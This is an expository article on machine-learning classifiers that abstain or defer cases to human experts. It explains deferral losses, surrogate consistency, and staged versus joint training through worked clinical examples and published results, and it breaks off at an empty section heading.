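# Learning to reject and defer: how handing some predictions to humans changes what a model is trained to minimise

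## What rejecting and deferring are, and what the combined loss counts

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system either answers each case itself or passes it to an expert, usually a person, whose answer is final. A hospital might use software to check some chest X-rays for pneumonia and have a radiologist read the rest. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe Facebook's content moderation similarly, with an algorithm filtering out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screening the others.

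In 1957 and again in 1970, C. K. Chow analysed classifiers that may decline to answer, and most of the later theory starts from his work. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the phrase "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly* and argued that a model working alongside a human should be trained for their combined accuracy. For example, each patient gets one diagnosis, from either the software or the radiologist, and the hospital wants fewer wrong diagnoses in total. Training a model to minimise that total is a different, harder problem than training it to be accurate on its own.

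### Counting errors, and what training minimises instead

In ordinary classification, a classifier h is a function that takes an input X (the pixels of an X-ray) and predicts its true label Y (pneumonia or no pneumonia). The natural measure of failure is the zero-one loss, 1{h(X)≠Y}, where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Its average over all cases is the error rate.

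Almost nobody trains on the error rate directly. Most modern training uses gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter of the model moved slightly, then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The error count gives no such direction because a tiny change to a parameter almost always leaves every prediction the same, so the slope is zero. Occasionally a prediction flips and the count jumps by one. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the stochastic gradient method fails entirely on this objective, and that minimising the error count on a training set is NP-hard even for linear rules, meaning that no known algorithm solves every such problem in a practical amount of time as the problems grow.

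So training minimises a surrogate loss, a smoother function that replaces the error count. The usual one is cross-entropy. The model produces a score for each class, a formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Every small change in the scores changes the loss a little, so training can always use the slope of the loss to adjust the model.

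Cross-entropy is also convex in the scores, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global one. With a linear model, the loss is also convex in the parameters, so training can reliably find the best setting. This isn't true of deep networks, though people train them with the same losses and get good results.

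Many surrogates also lie above the zero-one loss everywhere (cross-entropy does if the logarithm is to base 2). The introductory survey *Supervised Classification* (2017) explains that this is attractive because the error rate on the training set can then be no higher than the surrogate's value there. However, minimising the surrogate does not necessarily minimise the number of errors.

### Rejection at a fixed price

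Chow's problem adds one option. The classifier may abstain, and abstaining costs a fixed amount c, less than the cost of a mistake. A second function, the rejector r, makes that choice: r(X)=0 means that the classifier answers, and r(X)=1 means that it does not. Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, write the loss for one case in a form equivalent to this:

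1{h(X)≠Y}·1{r(X)=0} + c·1{r(X)=1}

The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and c for a rejection. Ni and colleagues mention that in practice someone may gather more information or ask an expert after a rejection, but the loss is still c whatever happens next.

To find the best rule, fix a single input x and write η_k(x) for the probability that its true label is k. Answering k is wrong with probability 1−η_k(x), so the cheapest answer is the likeliest class, at an average cost of 1−max η_k(x). Rejecting costs c. The system should therefore reject whenever

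max η_k(x) < 1−c

which is Chow's rule. If c is 0.2, the classifier should answer only when its best guess has at least an 80% chance of being right. With two classes, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) spells out for that same price, the rule is to answer "positive" when the probability of a positive is above 0.8, "negative" when it is below 0.2, and to reject in between. It makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are on the same side of the cut-off. The price has to be below one half for any of this to matter with two classes, because the likelier of two classes always has a probability of at least one half and guessing would otherwise be no dearer than abstaining.

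Selective classification limits the share of cases the system may reject, rather than setting a penalty for each rejection, and minimises errors among the cases it keeps. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best rule has the same form as Chow's, rejecting cases when the classifier's expected error is above a cut-off. Neither calculation includes an expert's mistakes.

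### Charging for the expert's own mistakes

Madras and colleagues use the example of a model that detects melanoma to show that a fixed penalty c for passing a case to a doctor doesn't account for how well the doctor handles different kinds of cases. The model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so it passes those patients to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. For an illness the doctor knows well, the model should pass on more patients than its own confidence would suggest.

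Deferral replaces the price with the expert's actual error. Write M for the expert's answer. The deferral loss, in the form that Mozannar and Sontag gave it, is

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(X)≠Y}·1{r(X)=0} + 1{M≠Y}·1{r(X)=1} ]

E is the average over the cases the system will receive and over the expert's answers, since a person may answer differently on two similar images. The first product equals 1 only when the classifier keeps the case and gets it wrong, and the second only when the case goes to the expert and the expert gets it wrong. Exactly one of r=0 and r=1 holds for each case, so each case adds either 0 or 1, and the average is the team's error rate.

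Suppose that, out of ten X-rays, a classifier alone would misread three and a radiologist alone would misread two. The rejector defers four images to the radiologist, including two of the three that the classifier would misread. Both of the images the radiologist would misread are among the six that the classifier keeps. The team then makes one error in ten, fewer than either would make alone. If someone retrains the classifier so that it misreads all four deferred images and reads the other six as before, it would make five errors in ten on its own. The deferral loss would still be 0.1, because it counts the classifier's errors only on the images the classifier keeps.

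Measuring this loss requires the expert's answer for each example, in addition to the input and the truth used in ordinary training. The truth must come from a source other than that expert. For X-rays, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Who Should Predict?* that the truth, Y, could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, and the expert's answer, M, the reading of one radiologist who took no part in it.

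### The best rule, case by case

If h and r can be any functions at all, the choice made at one input places no limit on the choice at another, and the loss can be minimised one input at a time. Write α(x) for P(M=Y | X=x), the chance that the expert is right on an input like x. There is one available action for each class, plus deferral. Answering k has an expected error of 1−η_k(x). Deferring has an expected error of 1−α(x). Picking the smallest gives

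h\*(x) = the class k with the largest η_k(x)

r\*(x) = 1 if α(x) ≥ max η_k(x), and 0 otherwise

Under this rule, the model predicts the most likely class but defers when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as that class's probability. In a tie, either choice gives the same expected loss. Mozannar and Sontag prove this as a proposition, and later work extends it. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) shows that with several experts, α(x) becomes the highest of their chances of being right on the case. If the classifier is already fixed and imperfect, its own expected loss is compared with the expert's, which *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) presents as a version of Chow's rule.

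If an X-ray has class probabilities (0.7, 0.3), the classifier's best answer is the first class, which will be wrong 30% of the time. If the radiologist is right on 80% of such images, deferring lowers the expected error to 20%, so the system should defer. If the radiologist is right on only 60%, deferring raises it to 40%, so the classifier should answer.

Chow's rule compares 0.7 with 1−c and does not use the radiologist's accuracy, so it rejects the image in both situations when c is below 0.3 and keeps it in both when c is above 0.3. Setting c to 0.2 for a good radiologist and 0.4 for a weaker one works when they are different people, but not when the same radiologist reads one kind of image with 80% accuracy and another with 60%. Suppose the two kinds are equally common and both have class probabilities of (0.7, 0.3). Rejecting every image gives an average error of 0.3, and so does keeping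 every image. The deferral rule passes the first kind to the radiologist and keeps the second, for an average error of 0.25, which no single value of c can achieve.

Mozannar and Sontag also allow a fee for the expert's time, added to the loss from the expert's errors. In the example, a fee of 0.15 would raise the expected loss of deferring to the 80% radiologist from 0.2 to 0.35, so the classifier should then keep the image instead of deferring.

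Anyone who sees only the input x can be right at most 70% of the time on such a case, because whatever mixture of answers they give, their chance of being right is a weighted average of 0.7 and 0.3. The radiologist who reaches 80% must therefore be using other information, such as the patient's medical records, an example given by Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) note for the same reason in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that an expert may outperform even the best possible classifier. An expert with no extra information could at most equal that classifier. Real classifiers fall short of it, however, so an expert can be worth consulting even when they see only the same image as the model.

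### Rejection as a special case

Madras and colleagues proved that rejection is equivalent to deferral to an expert whose loss is the same number a on every case. Each deferred case adds the expert's loss plus a fixed penalty γ to the combined loss, for a total of a + γ. Setting γ = c − a makes the deferral objective identical to the rejection objective, in which each rejected case adds a penalty c. In the simplest instance, the expert is never wrong, so a = 0 and γ = c.

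When the loss is an error count, a fallible person's loss is 0 on some cases and 1 on others. The objectives still agree if the person's average loss is the same for every x, because x is the rejector's only input. If a radiologist is right on 80% of images of every kind, deferring adds an average loss of 0.2 whatever the image shows, and the deferral rule becomes Chow's rule with c = 0.2. A fixed penalty is therefore a reasonable model of someone who is equally accurate on every kind of case. Madras and colleagues expected few real decision-makers to fit that description.

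### Why the classifier should change at all

In the best rule, the expert appears in the formula for r\* but not in the formula for h\*. The best classifier predicts the most likely class, as it would if no expert existed. Mozannar and Sontag explain that "if we don't defer we have to do our best". On deferred cases the classifier's answer doesn't affect the loss, so the most likely class is as good as any other.

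With unlimited data and no limits on the choice of function, then, one could train the classifier as usual, estimate the expert's accuracy separately, and compare it with the classifier's. Changing how the classifier is trained can therefore help only when the data or the choice of function is limited.

The account so far omits the limits on models. A linear classifier or a small network cannot predict the most likely class for every input, so it matters whether its errors fall on cases that the expert can take. Joint training, which chooses h and r together, can therefore beat staged training, which fits h first and then r. Charusaie and colleagues proved that the worst-case gap between the two shrinks as the classifier's class of models becomes rich enough relative to the rejector's.

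Data are limited too. Even a flexible model needs many examples to learn a complicated boundary, and learning it is unnecessary in a region where the expert will decide anyway. Expert answers are even scarcer. For example, a hospital may have a large archive of labelled X-rays but only a few hundred readings by the radiologist who will work with the system.

Like the plain error count, the deferral loss is flat except where it jumps, so training must minimise a surrogate loss instead. The deferral loss also multiplies a term that depends on the classifier's choice by one that depends on the rejector's, which makes a convex surrogate harder to find. A surrogate that works well for ordinary classification may produce the wrong classifier or the wrong rejector once deferral is possible.

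### Two tests for a surrogate

Researchers judge a proposed surrogate mainly by whether minimising it also minimises the loss they care about. This test has two common versions.

A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and any function allowed, also minimises the true loss. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, state this as a limit. As the surrogate's average value approaches the lowest any function could reach, the deferral loss must approach its own lowest value.

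In ordinary classification, for example, a model can give the X-ray with probabilities (0.7, 0.3) a single score s, where a positive score means the first class. The average cross-entropy is 0.7·log(1+e^(−s)) + 0.3·log(1+e^s), which is lowest at s = log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. This score is positive, so the minimiser picks the more likely class, as it does for every other pair of unequal probabilities.

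Convexity alone does not ensure this. Suppose three classes are numbered 1, 2 and 3, and a model is trained to output a single number by minimising the squared difference from the label, which is a convex loss. For an input whose label is 1 with probability 0.4 and 3 with probability 0.6, the best output is the average, 2.2. The nearest class is 2, which never occurs for this input, and more data will not help. A Bayes-consistent surrogate for deferral must meet a stricter requirement, because its minimiser must pick the most likely class on the cases it keeps and also defer the (0.7, 0.3) image to the 80% radiologist but not to the 60% one.

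The weakness of Bayes-consistency is that it assumes the search can cover any function. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, calls it "not relevant" when the search covers only a restricted class of models, as it always does in practice. Mozannar and Sontag cite a result showing that if even the best linear classifier for two classes makes some errors, one trained with a convex surrogate can have an arbitrarily high error rate.

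The other test takes the restriction into account. A surrogate is realizable-consistent if minimising it gives a pair with zero error whenever the limited class of models contains one. Suppose a single number from 0 to 10 summarises each X-ray, and the classifier and the rejector may each use one cut-off on that number. Below 4, sick and healthy patients are mixed without any pattern, but the radiologist always gets them right. Between 4 and 7 everyone is healthy, and above 7 everyone has pneumonia. A rejector that defers below 4 and a classifier that predicts pneumonia above 7 therefore make no errors. Minimising a realizable-consistent surrogate over pairs of cut-offs must give a perfect pair here and in every other situation where one exists. If a surrogate still gives weight to the classifier's mistakes below 4, minimising it may give a different cut-off that leads to errors.

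For deferral, neither property implies the other. Realizable consistency applies only when some pair makes no errors, which is not the case for most real data. Bayes-consistency doesn't guarantee that a search limited to cut-offs or lines will find a perfect pair, even when one exists among them. Both properties concern the exact minimum or the limit, so neither determines how close a model trained on a finite sample will come to the optimum.

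Researchers have not settled whether Bayes-consistency or consistency for the restricted class matters more in practice. Zhong cites 2013 experiments by Long and Servedio in ordinary classification, in which losses that were consistent for the restricted class but not Bayes-consistent performed significantly better than a loss known to be Bayes-consistent. Mozannar and Sontag wrote in 2020 that the answer for deferral was not immediately clear, though they leaned towards Bayes-consistency because of their own experiments.

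## Two patient groups and one linear classifier: when separate training loses and when it wins

Suppose 60% of a clinic's patients are in group A and 40% are in group B. Every patient has two test results, each positive half the time and independent of the other. In group A the first test always gives the correct diagnosis and the second is worthless, and in group B the reverse is true.

A linear classifier multiplies each test result by a weight, adds the two numbers, and predicts disease if the total is above a cut-off. The classifier here sees the test results but not the group, so it applies the same weights to every patient and can't fit both groups. With more weight on the first test, it can be right about everyone in A and half of B, and with more weight on the second, the reverse. The best compromise is to predict disease only when both tests are positive, which is right for 75% of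 each group.

The expert is a doctor who is right about 95% of the patients in A and 50% of those in B, whatever the tests show. The rejector's only input is the group, so it has four options.

| Rejector | Team accuracy if the classifier fits A | Team accuracy if the classifier fits B |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everyone | 80% | 70% |
| Defers A | 77% | 97% |
| Defers B | 80% | 50% |
| Defers everyone | 77% | 77% |

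Staged training begins with the classifier alone, so only the top row matters at first. Fitting A gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%, fitting B gives 70%, and the compromise gives 75%, so the classifier fits A. This limits the rejector to the left-hand column, where the highest accuracy is 80%. Deferring cannot improve on this because the classifier is already perfect in group A, where the doctor would only add mistakes, and both are no better than guessing in group B.

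Joint training can choose any cell. In the best one, the classifier fits group B and the doctor takes group A, which gives an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 1 = 97%. The remaining 3% are the doctor's errors in group A. Used alone, this classifier is ten percentage points less accurate than the one staged training picks.

Improving one part at a time doesn't find this pair. Start with a classifier that fits A and a rejector that keeps everyone, which together reach 80%. No other rejector does better with that classifier, and refitting the classifier to B while it still has to handle everyone lowers the accuracy to 70%. Deferring B first doesn't help, because refitting the classifier then gives 50%. A method that accepts only improvements therefore stays at 80%. To reach 97%, it must change both parts at once or accept a temporary drop in accuracy, for example by deferring A first (77%) and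 then refitting the classifier.

Staged training does worse here because a classifier trained alone fits group A, which is also the group the doctor is good at. If A were 45% of the patients, the classifier would fit B, the rejector would defer A, and the two methods would give the same result.

A rejector that also took the test results as input would recover part of the lost accuracy. It could pick out the patients in B whose two results disagree. The staged classifier gets all of these patients wrong and the doctor gets half of them right, so deferring them would raise the team's accuracy to 90%. Joint training with the same rejector reaches 98.5%.

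### Comparing two confidences

The usual staged method comes from *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019). Raghu and colleagues took a neural network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the back of the eye, and left it unchanged. They estimated the network's error on each photograph, used a separate predictor to estimate the doctors' error, and ranked the photographs by the difference. The network then handled the photographs on which its estimated advantage over the doctors was largest.

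Doctors alone made errors on about 5.5% of the photographs and the network alone on 4%. Dividing the work between them reduced this to roughly 3.5%, even though the network was better on average. The network's errors were concentrated on a small set of images, and it made none on about 40% of the photographs. However, some of the gain came from extra human effort per image, because several doctors can look at each photograph the network doesn't take.

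Mozannar and Sontag describe the method as a comparison of confidence scores. One model, the classifier, predicts the label, and another predicts whether the expert will be right. The expert decides the case if the second model's score is higher. With unlimited data and unrestricted models, this gives the best rule. They object that the classifier never adapts to the expert's strengths and weaknesses, and they illustrate this with a two-group picture much like the clinic.

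In Mozannar and Sontag's picture, a straight boundary separates the labels well in the smaller group. The larger group has two clusters. One needs a complicated curved boundary, which the expert knows. In the other, the labels overlap so much that nobody could separate them from the input X alone, but the expert has side information, such as a patient's history, and is always right. The classifier and the rejector may each use one straight boundary. A classifier trained alone is trained to reduce the average error over everyone and will probably separate the labels in neither group. The better pair uses the rejector's boundary to send the larger group to the expert and the classifier's to label the smaller one. They also simulated 200 random versions of a similar setting, in which joint training did better on average.

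A larger classifier with enough data could learn the curved boundary and handle the first cluster without the expert. The second cluster would still need to go to the expert, and the rejector has to identify those cases without access to the information that makes the expert better at them.

### A proof for models that change gradually

The clinic's classifier jumps from one fit to another. In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved a related result for models whose parameters can change by small amounts. They use "triage" to mean deferral with a limit on the share of cases sent to the expert.

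They first show that a limit on deferrals only adds a threshold to the best rule for a fixed classifier: its expected loss must exceed the expert's by more than that amount. Now take the classifier with the lowest average loss over all cases, the one best suited to full automation. At that minimum the gradient, which collects the slopes of the average loss with respect to each parameter, is zero. It is also the sum of a part from the cases that the rejector keeps and a part from those it defers:

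G_kept + G_deferred = 0

If G_deferred is not zero, G_kept can't be zero either. The classifier affects the team's loss only through the kept cases. A small step in the direction that lowers the loss on those cases therefore lowers the team's loss, even with the same rejector, so the best classifier for full automation is not the best one for the team.

The condition fails for a model flexible enough to make the best possible prediction at every input, because the expected gradient is then zero for each input separately. This agrees with the earlier result that the expert doesn't change the best unrestricted classifier. The proof doesn't give the size of the improvement or cover every case in which staged training loses. In the clinic, the staged rejector defers no one, so G_deferred is zero, but a different classifier and rejector together do 17 points better.

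Okati and colleagues tested the idea on 72 simulated points. The true value followed a gentle S-shaped curve on two stretches of the input and a steep one on the other two. The model was an S-shaped curve with one adjustable steepness, so it couldn't match both. A simulated expert gave the true value plus noise, with less noise on the steep stretches.

The model trained for full automation had an average squared error of 0.0053 alone and 0.0020 with its best rejector. The model trained for the team reached 0.0009 with its own best rejector. When Okati and colleagues paired the team-trained model with the other model's rejector, the error rose to 0.0031, which is worse than the 0.0020 from staged training. The team-trained model did not fit some stretches of the input at all, so it needed a rejector that deferred on those stretches.

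Their training method ranks the training cases by the classifier's loss minus the expert's, gives the highest-ranked cases to the expert, trains the classifier further on the rest, and repeats. The ranking uses true labels and expert answers, which aren't available for new cases, so a separate rejector learns to imitate it at the end.

Under mild conditions each round lowers the loss, but the method is guaranteed only to reach a local minimum of the loss on the training set. In the clinic example, if the loss counted errors, the method would start by keeping every patient and stay at 80%. For some convex losses, Okati and colleagues also bound how far the result can be from the best pair. That bound doesn't shrink to zero with more rounds, and it becomes infinite if the expert may take every case.

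Okati and colleagues tested the method on real data: 24,783 tweets labelled for hate speech and 10,000 images of galaxies. On both datasets, its lowest test error was below those of the four methods they compared it with, including a staged version that trained the classifier on every case. The true label was the most common answer from a group of people, and the expert's answers were individual answers from the same group, so an "expert error" here means disagreeing with the group's most common answer.

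### How much staged training can lose

Charusaie and colleagues asked how large the gap between staged and joint training can be when there are two possible labels. They measured the richness of a class of models by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is 3. Write d_H for the VC dimension of the classifier's class, H, and d_R for that of the rejector's class, R. They define the gap as

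gap = inf over (H, R) of sup over (data, expert) of [ L_staged − L_joint ]

where L_staged and L_joint are the team error rates of the two methods. The supremum, or "sup", looks for the data and expert on which staged training loses the most. The infimum, or "inf", looks for the pair of classes with the given VC dimensions that makes this worst case as mild as possible. The theorem is

1/(d_H + 1) ≤ gap ≤ d_R/d_H

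The comparison assumes that both methods find their exact optimum on the true distribution, so the gap does not come from small samples or a poor surrogate loss. It also leaves out the difficulty of computing the best pair, which is hard even for linear models.

The lower bound comes from an example with four patients at the corners of a square. Opposite corners have the same label and neighbouring corners have different ones, so a line can classify any three corners correctly but not all four. Each corner has about a quarter of the cases, with one slightly more common and another slightly less. The expert is wrong only on the least common corner.

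A classifier trained alone misclassifies the least common corner, because that minimises its own error. The expert is wrong there too, so the team's error is about 25% whatever the rejector does. A jointly trained classifier misclassifies the most common corner instead, but the rejector defers those cases to the expert, so the team's error is zero. The gap is 1/4, which is 1/(d_H + 1) for lines in a plane.

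The general proof does the same with d_H + 1 points. The classifier must be able to fit any d_H of them but not all, and the rejector must be able to treat two chosen points differently. Linear classifiers have such sets of points in any number of dimensions, but some classes do not, although the theorem states the bound for every class. For example, a class that can label ten chosen inputs freely but must answer "healthy" everywhere else has VC dimension 10, so the theorem would give a gap of at least 1/11. But its answer on one input never limits its answer on another, so training it alone does not make the team perform worse.

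The upper bound also applies more narrowly than it seems to. Charusaie and colleagues proved it for one specially chosen pair of classes, in which classifiers can label at most d_H inputs "disease" and rejectors can defer at most d_R. Deferring d_R inputs frees at most d_R "disease" labels to use elsewhere, and the least valuable d_R of d_H such labels can account for at most d_R/d_H of the error. One favourable pair is enough to bound an infimum, but it doesn't limit the loss from staged training with linear classifiers or neural networks.

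The theorem therefore gives little information about large networks. If d_H is a million, the lower bound is about one in a million. If the rejector is a network of the same size, the upper bound is 1, which any error rate satisfies. Charusaie and colleagues interpret the result to mean that training a rich classifier may not require knowing how the expert performs, even when the team still needs the expert's answers. They caution against concluding that a large enough classifier makes the expert unnecessary.

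Their experiment supports that reading. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, with a simulated expert who is perfect on five classes and guesses on the other five. As they enlarged the classifier's network and kept the rejector's fixed, the advantage of joint training shrank. They used the number of parameters as a rough substitute for VC dimension, and the task had ten labels instead of the theorem's two.

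### When few cases carry the expert's answer

Joint training needs the expert's answer on every case it learns from. Staged training needs those answers only for the rejector, so its classifier can also learn from labelled cases the expert hasn't read. If a hospital has 40,000 labelled X-rays but its own radiologist's answers for only 400 of them, it could train the staged classifier on all 40,000, a hundred times as many as joint training could use.

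Charusaie and colleagues compared upper bounds on the error of the two methods. Each bound includes a penalty that grows with the richness of the classifier's class and falls as the number of training cases rises. The cases that count are those without expert answers in the staged bound and those with them in the joint bound. The penalty typically falls with the square root of the number of cases, so the hospital's archive would make it about ten times smaller in the staged bound than in the joint one. Both bounds still include a penalty for learning the rejector from the 400 readings.

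The result assumes that the best possible classifier belongs to the class being searched. That assumption removes the main disadvantage of staged training, because a classifier that is best everywhere is also best on whichever cases the rejector keeps. The assumption fails in the clinic because no linear classifier is right in both groups, and staged training would stay at 80% even with a million more records. The result also compares guarantees, and a method with a weaker guarantee can still have the lower error.

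Charusaie and colleagues varied the share of CIFAR-10 images with an expert answer and ran ten trials. Staged training was more accurate than joint training when most images had no expert answer. They also tried training the network on all the labels first and then jointly on the images with expert answers. This improved on plain joint training but was still less accurate than staged training when expert answers were scarce.

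When data of every kind are scarce, joint training can outperform separate training. Mozannar and Sontag trained on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, all with answers from a similar simulated expert. The confidence comparison reached 62.33% accuracy and their joint method reached 70.12%. One reason they give is that the confidence comparison trains two networks on the same small sample, while their method trains only one.

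Mozannar and Sontag also found a way for joint training to use images without expert answers. The CIFAR10H dataset has about fifty human annotations for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They simulated an average annotator by sampling from these annotations, and used half of the images to train a model that predicts when the annotator will be wrong. They then used the model's predictions in place of the missing answers for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which let them train jointly on all of them.

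The joint system was right on 96.29% of the remaining images and the staged one on 95.09%. The simulated annotator alone averaged 95.22%, so the staged system was no better than sending every image to the annotator. But the joint system deferred about 48% of the images and the staged one about 21%, so some of the joint system's extra accuracy may have come from deferring more than twice as often.

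### Adding a rejector to a finished model

Staged training may also be the only affordable choice. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, point out that the classifier is often already trained, after hours or days of costly computation, and that retraining it together with a rejector would be too expensive. They studied rejection at a fixed price c. In their two-stage method, the classifier first trains with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy. A rejector then learns a score s(x) and rejects when the score is zero or higher. One version of its loss, with the sign changed to match the convention here, is

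1{h(x)≠y}·e^(−s(x)) + c·e^(s(x))

The first term is large if the classifier is wrong and the rejector keeps the case, and the second is large if the rejector turns the case away. Because h is fixed, the first factor is a known 0 or 1 for each training case, and the loss is convex in s. If the classifier is wrong with probability p on inputs like x, the average loss is lowest at s = ½·log(p/c), which is zero or higher exactly when p is at least c, as in Chow's rule.

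Mao and colleagues compared this approach with three single-stage losses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has a hundred classes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The table gives the average rejection loss over three runs.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.94% | 3.31% | 9.23% |
| Single-stage, Mozannar and Sontag's loss | 1.61% | 4.48% | 10.40% |
| Single-stage, loss by Cao and colleagues (2022) | 2.16% | 3.62% | 14.99% |
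| Single-stage, Mao and colleagues' own loss | 2.22% | 3.64% | 14.99% |

The two-stage method had the lowest loss on all three, but this may not be because it trains in stages, since the methods also use different loss functions. Mao and colleagues' own single-stage loss relies on mean absolute error, which they describe as hard to optimise, while the two-stage method can use cross-entropy.

The penalty for rejecting was also the same for every case, so there was no expert whose strengths the classifier could complement. This affects realizable consistency, the guarantee of finding a perfect pair of classifier and rejector if one exists. With a fixed penalty above zero, a perfect pair never rejects anything, so its classifier must be perfect by itself, and staged training can find it. With an expert, the classifier need not be perfect by itself. If the clinic's doctor were right about everyone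 in A, fitting B and deferring A would be perfect, but staged training would still fit A and end at 80%. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) extends the two-stage approach to several experts but states realizable consistency only for a constant penalty.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* takes the expert's performance into account. Post-hoc means that the classifier is already fixed. Each training case gets two weights, e^(−ℓ_h/γ) for the classifier and e^(−ℓ_M/γ) for the expert. Here ℓ_h and ℓ_M are their losses on that case, and γ is a setting. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and γ is 0.5, a right answer has weight 1 and a wrong one about 0.14. A small network then learns a score that is high where the classifier's weights are larger and low where the expert's are. The system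 defers cases whose score is below a cut-off. A hospital could change how many cases it defers by moving the cut-off, without retraining anything.

In the experiments, the classifier and the expert were both image-recognition networks of different sizes, and the expert was usually the larger one. The data came from CIFAR-100 and MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. Some tests used clean data, while others randomly changed labels in ten classes, made most classes rare, or gave the expert only 20% of the training examples outside its speciality. The other methods were a simple confidence cut-off, a two-stage surrogate, and two ways of estimating the expert's advantage directly. Each test had 11 runs.

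On clean data the methods performed similarly. On the altered data the density-ratio method was usually best or second best. The confidence cut-off and the two-stage surrogate did extremely badly with a specialist expert on DermaMNIST, the collection's skin-image set. The strongest rival predicted the difference between the classifier's and the expert's correctness. It beat the density-ratio method in that same test and on CIFAR-100 with rare classes, but failed with a specialist on PathMNIST, a tissue-image set. One of the two density-ratio versions also lost accuracy there. None of the methods retrained the classifier, so the results help in choosing a rejector for a finished model but don't measure what joint training would add.

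## The two-class rejection loss that failed with three classes

*Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) was the first paper to train a classifier and a separate rejector together. Its setting has two classes and a fixed penalty c for each rejection. Earlier methods trained only a classifier, whose score f(x) is positive for one class and negative for the other, and rejected the cases with scores close to zero. This looks natural because Chow's rule rejects cases where neither class is likely enough.

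Cortes and colleagues objected that a threshold on the classifier's own score is too restrictive when the classifier comes from a limited class of models. Take the earlier example of X-rays summarised by a number x from 0 to 10, with no pattern in the labels below 4, only healthy patients from 4 to 7 and only pneumonia above 7. The natural linear score is x − 7. At x = 1 it is −6, which looks like a very confident "healthy", although patients there are equally likely to be healthy or to have pneumonia. Rejecting every score within some distance of zero removes a band centred on x = 7, and a band wide enough to reach patients near x = 0 covers the whole scale. A separate rejector can reject only the patients below 4.

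### One sum in place of two conditions

Let y be +1 or −1, so that y·f(x) is positive when the classifier is right. As in the two-stage loss described earlier, the rejector produces a score s(x) and rejects when s(x) ≥ 0. The rejection loss is 1 if y·f(x) ≤ 0 and s(x) < 0, and c if s(x) ≥ 0.

The awkward part is that the first charge depends on two conditions at once. But if both numbers are at or below zero, so is their sum. A single condition on the sum therefore catches every wrong answer on a kept case, and a convex function can replace it:

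φ(α[y·f(x) + s(x)]) + c·ψ(−β·s(x))

In *Boosting with Abstention* (also 2016), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri give the rejector's score the opposite sign, r(x) = −s(x), so their version is φ(α[y·f(x) − r(x)]) + c·ψ(β·r(x)).

Here φ and ψ are convex, decreasing functions that are at least 1 whenever their input is zero or below, such as e^(−t). The first term is the penalty for mistakes on cases the classifier keeps. It falls as the classifier's answer improves or as s(x) rises. The second term is the penalty for rejecting, which rises with s(x). The positive constants α and β control how steeply the two terms change. The loss is jointly convex in the two scores because φ takes their sum and not their product.

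The single condition also covers some cases it shouldn't. If y·f(x) is 0.5 and s(x) is −2, the classifier keeps the case and classifies it correctly, but the sum is −1.5, so the first term is large. Whether the minimum still falls in the right place depends on α and β.

For φ and ψ both equal to e^(−t), Cortes and colleagues proved that the loss is Bayes-consistent if and only if

β/α = 2√((1−c)/c)

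For an input whose positive class has probability η, the best possible f gives an average loss of 2√(η(1−η))·e^(−αs) + c·e^(βs). The slope of this loss at s = 0 is cβ − 2α√(η(1−η)). If the slope is negative, the minimum is at a positive s and the system rejects. The slope should therefore change sign exactly where the likelier class has probability 1−c. Setting the slope to zero at that probability gives the formula. At c = 0.2, the ratio β/α is 4.

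Cortes and colleagues used this loss in a boosting algorithm, which builds its classifier and rejector by adding up many simple rules. In *Learning with Rejection* they had used hinge functions, which are straight lines cut off at zero, and taken the larger of the two terms instead of their sum. That version is Bayes-consistent with α = 1 and β = 1/(1−2c). They proved that the excess rejection loss, the amount above the lowest possible, is at most 1/((1−c)(1−2c)) times the excess surrogate loss. This factor is about 2.1 at c = 0.2 and 18 at c = 0.45.

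Cortes and colleagues compared the hinge version of the joint method with the standard confidence method, a double hinge loss that Bartlett and Wegkamp proposed in 2008, on seven small public datasets. At c = 0.25, the joint method had the lower rejection loss on six of the seven, significantly so on five. On the skin dataset its loss was 0.043, against 0.158 for the confidence method, although it rejected fewer cases (5.2% against 9.3%). When they adjusted the confidence method's threshold to reject the same share of skin cases as the joint method, its error on the remaining cases was 13.5%, against 3.0% for the joint method. The joint method did not have the lower loss on the liver dataset, where it rejected 98% of cases and had a loss of 0.248, just below the 0.25 loss from rejecting everything.

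### What a third class changes

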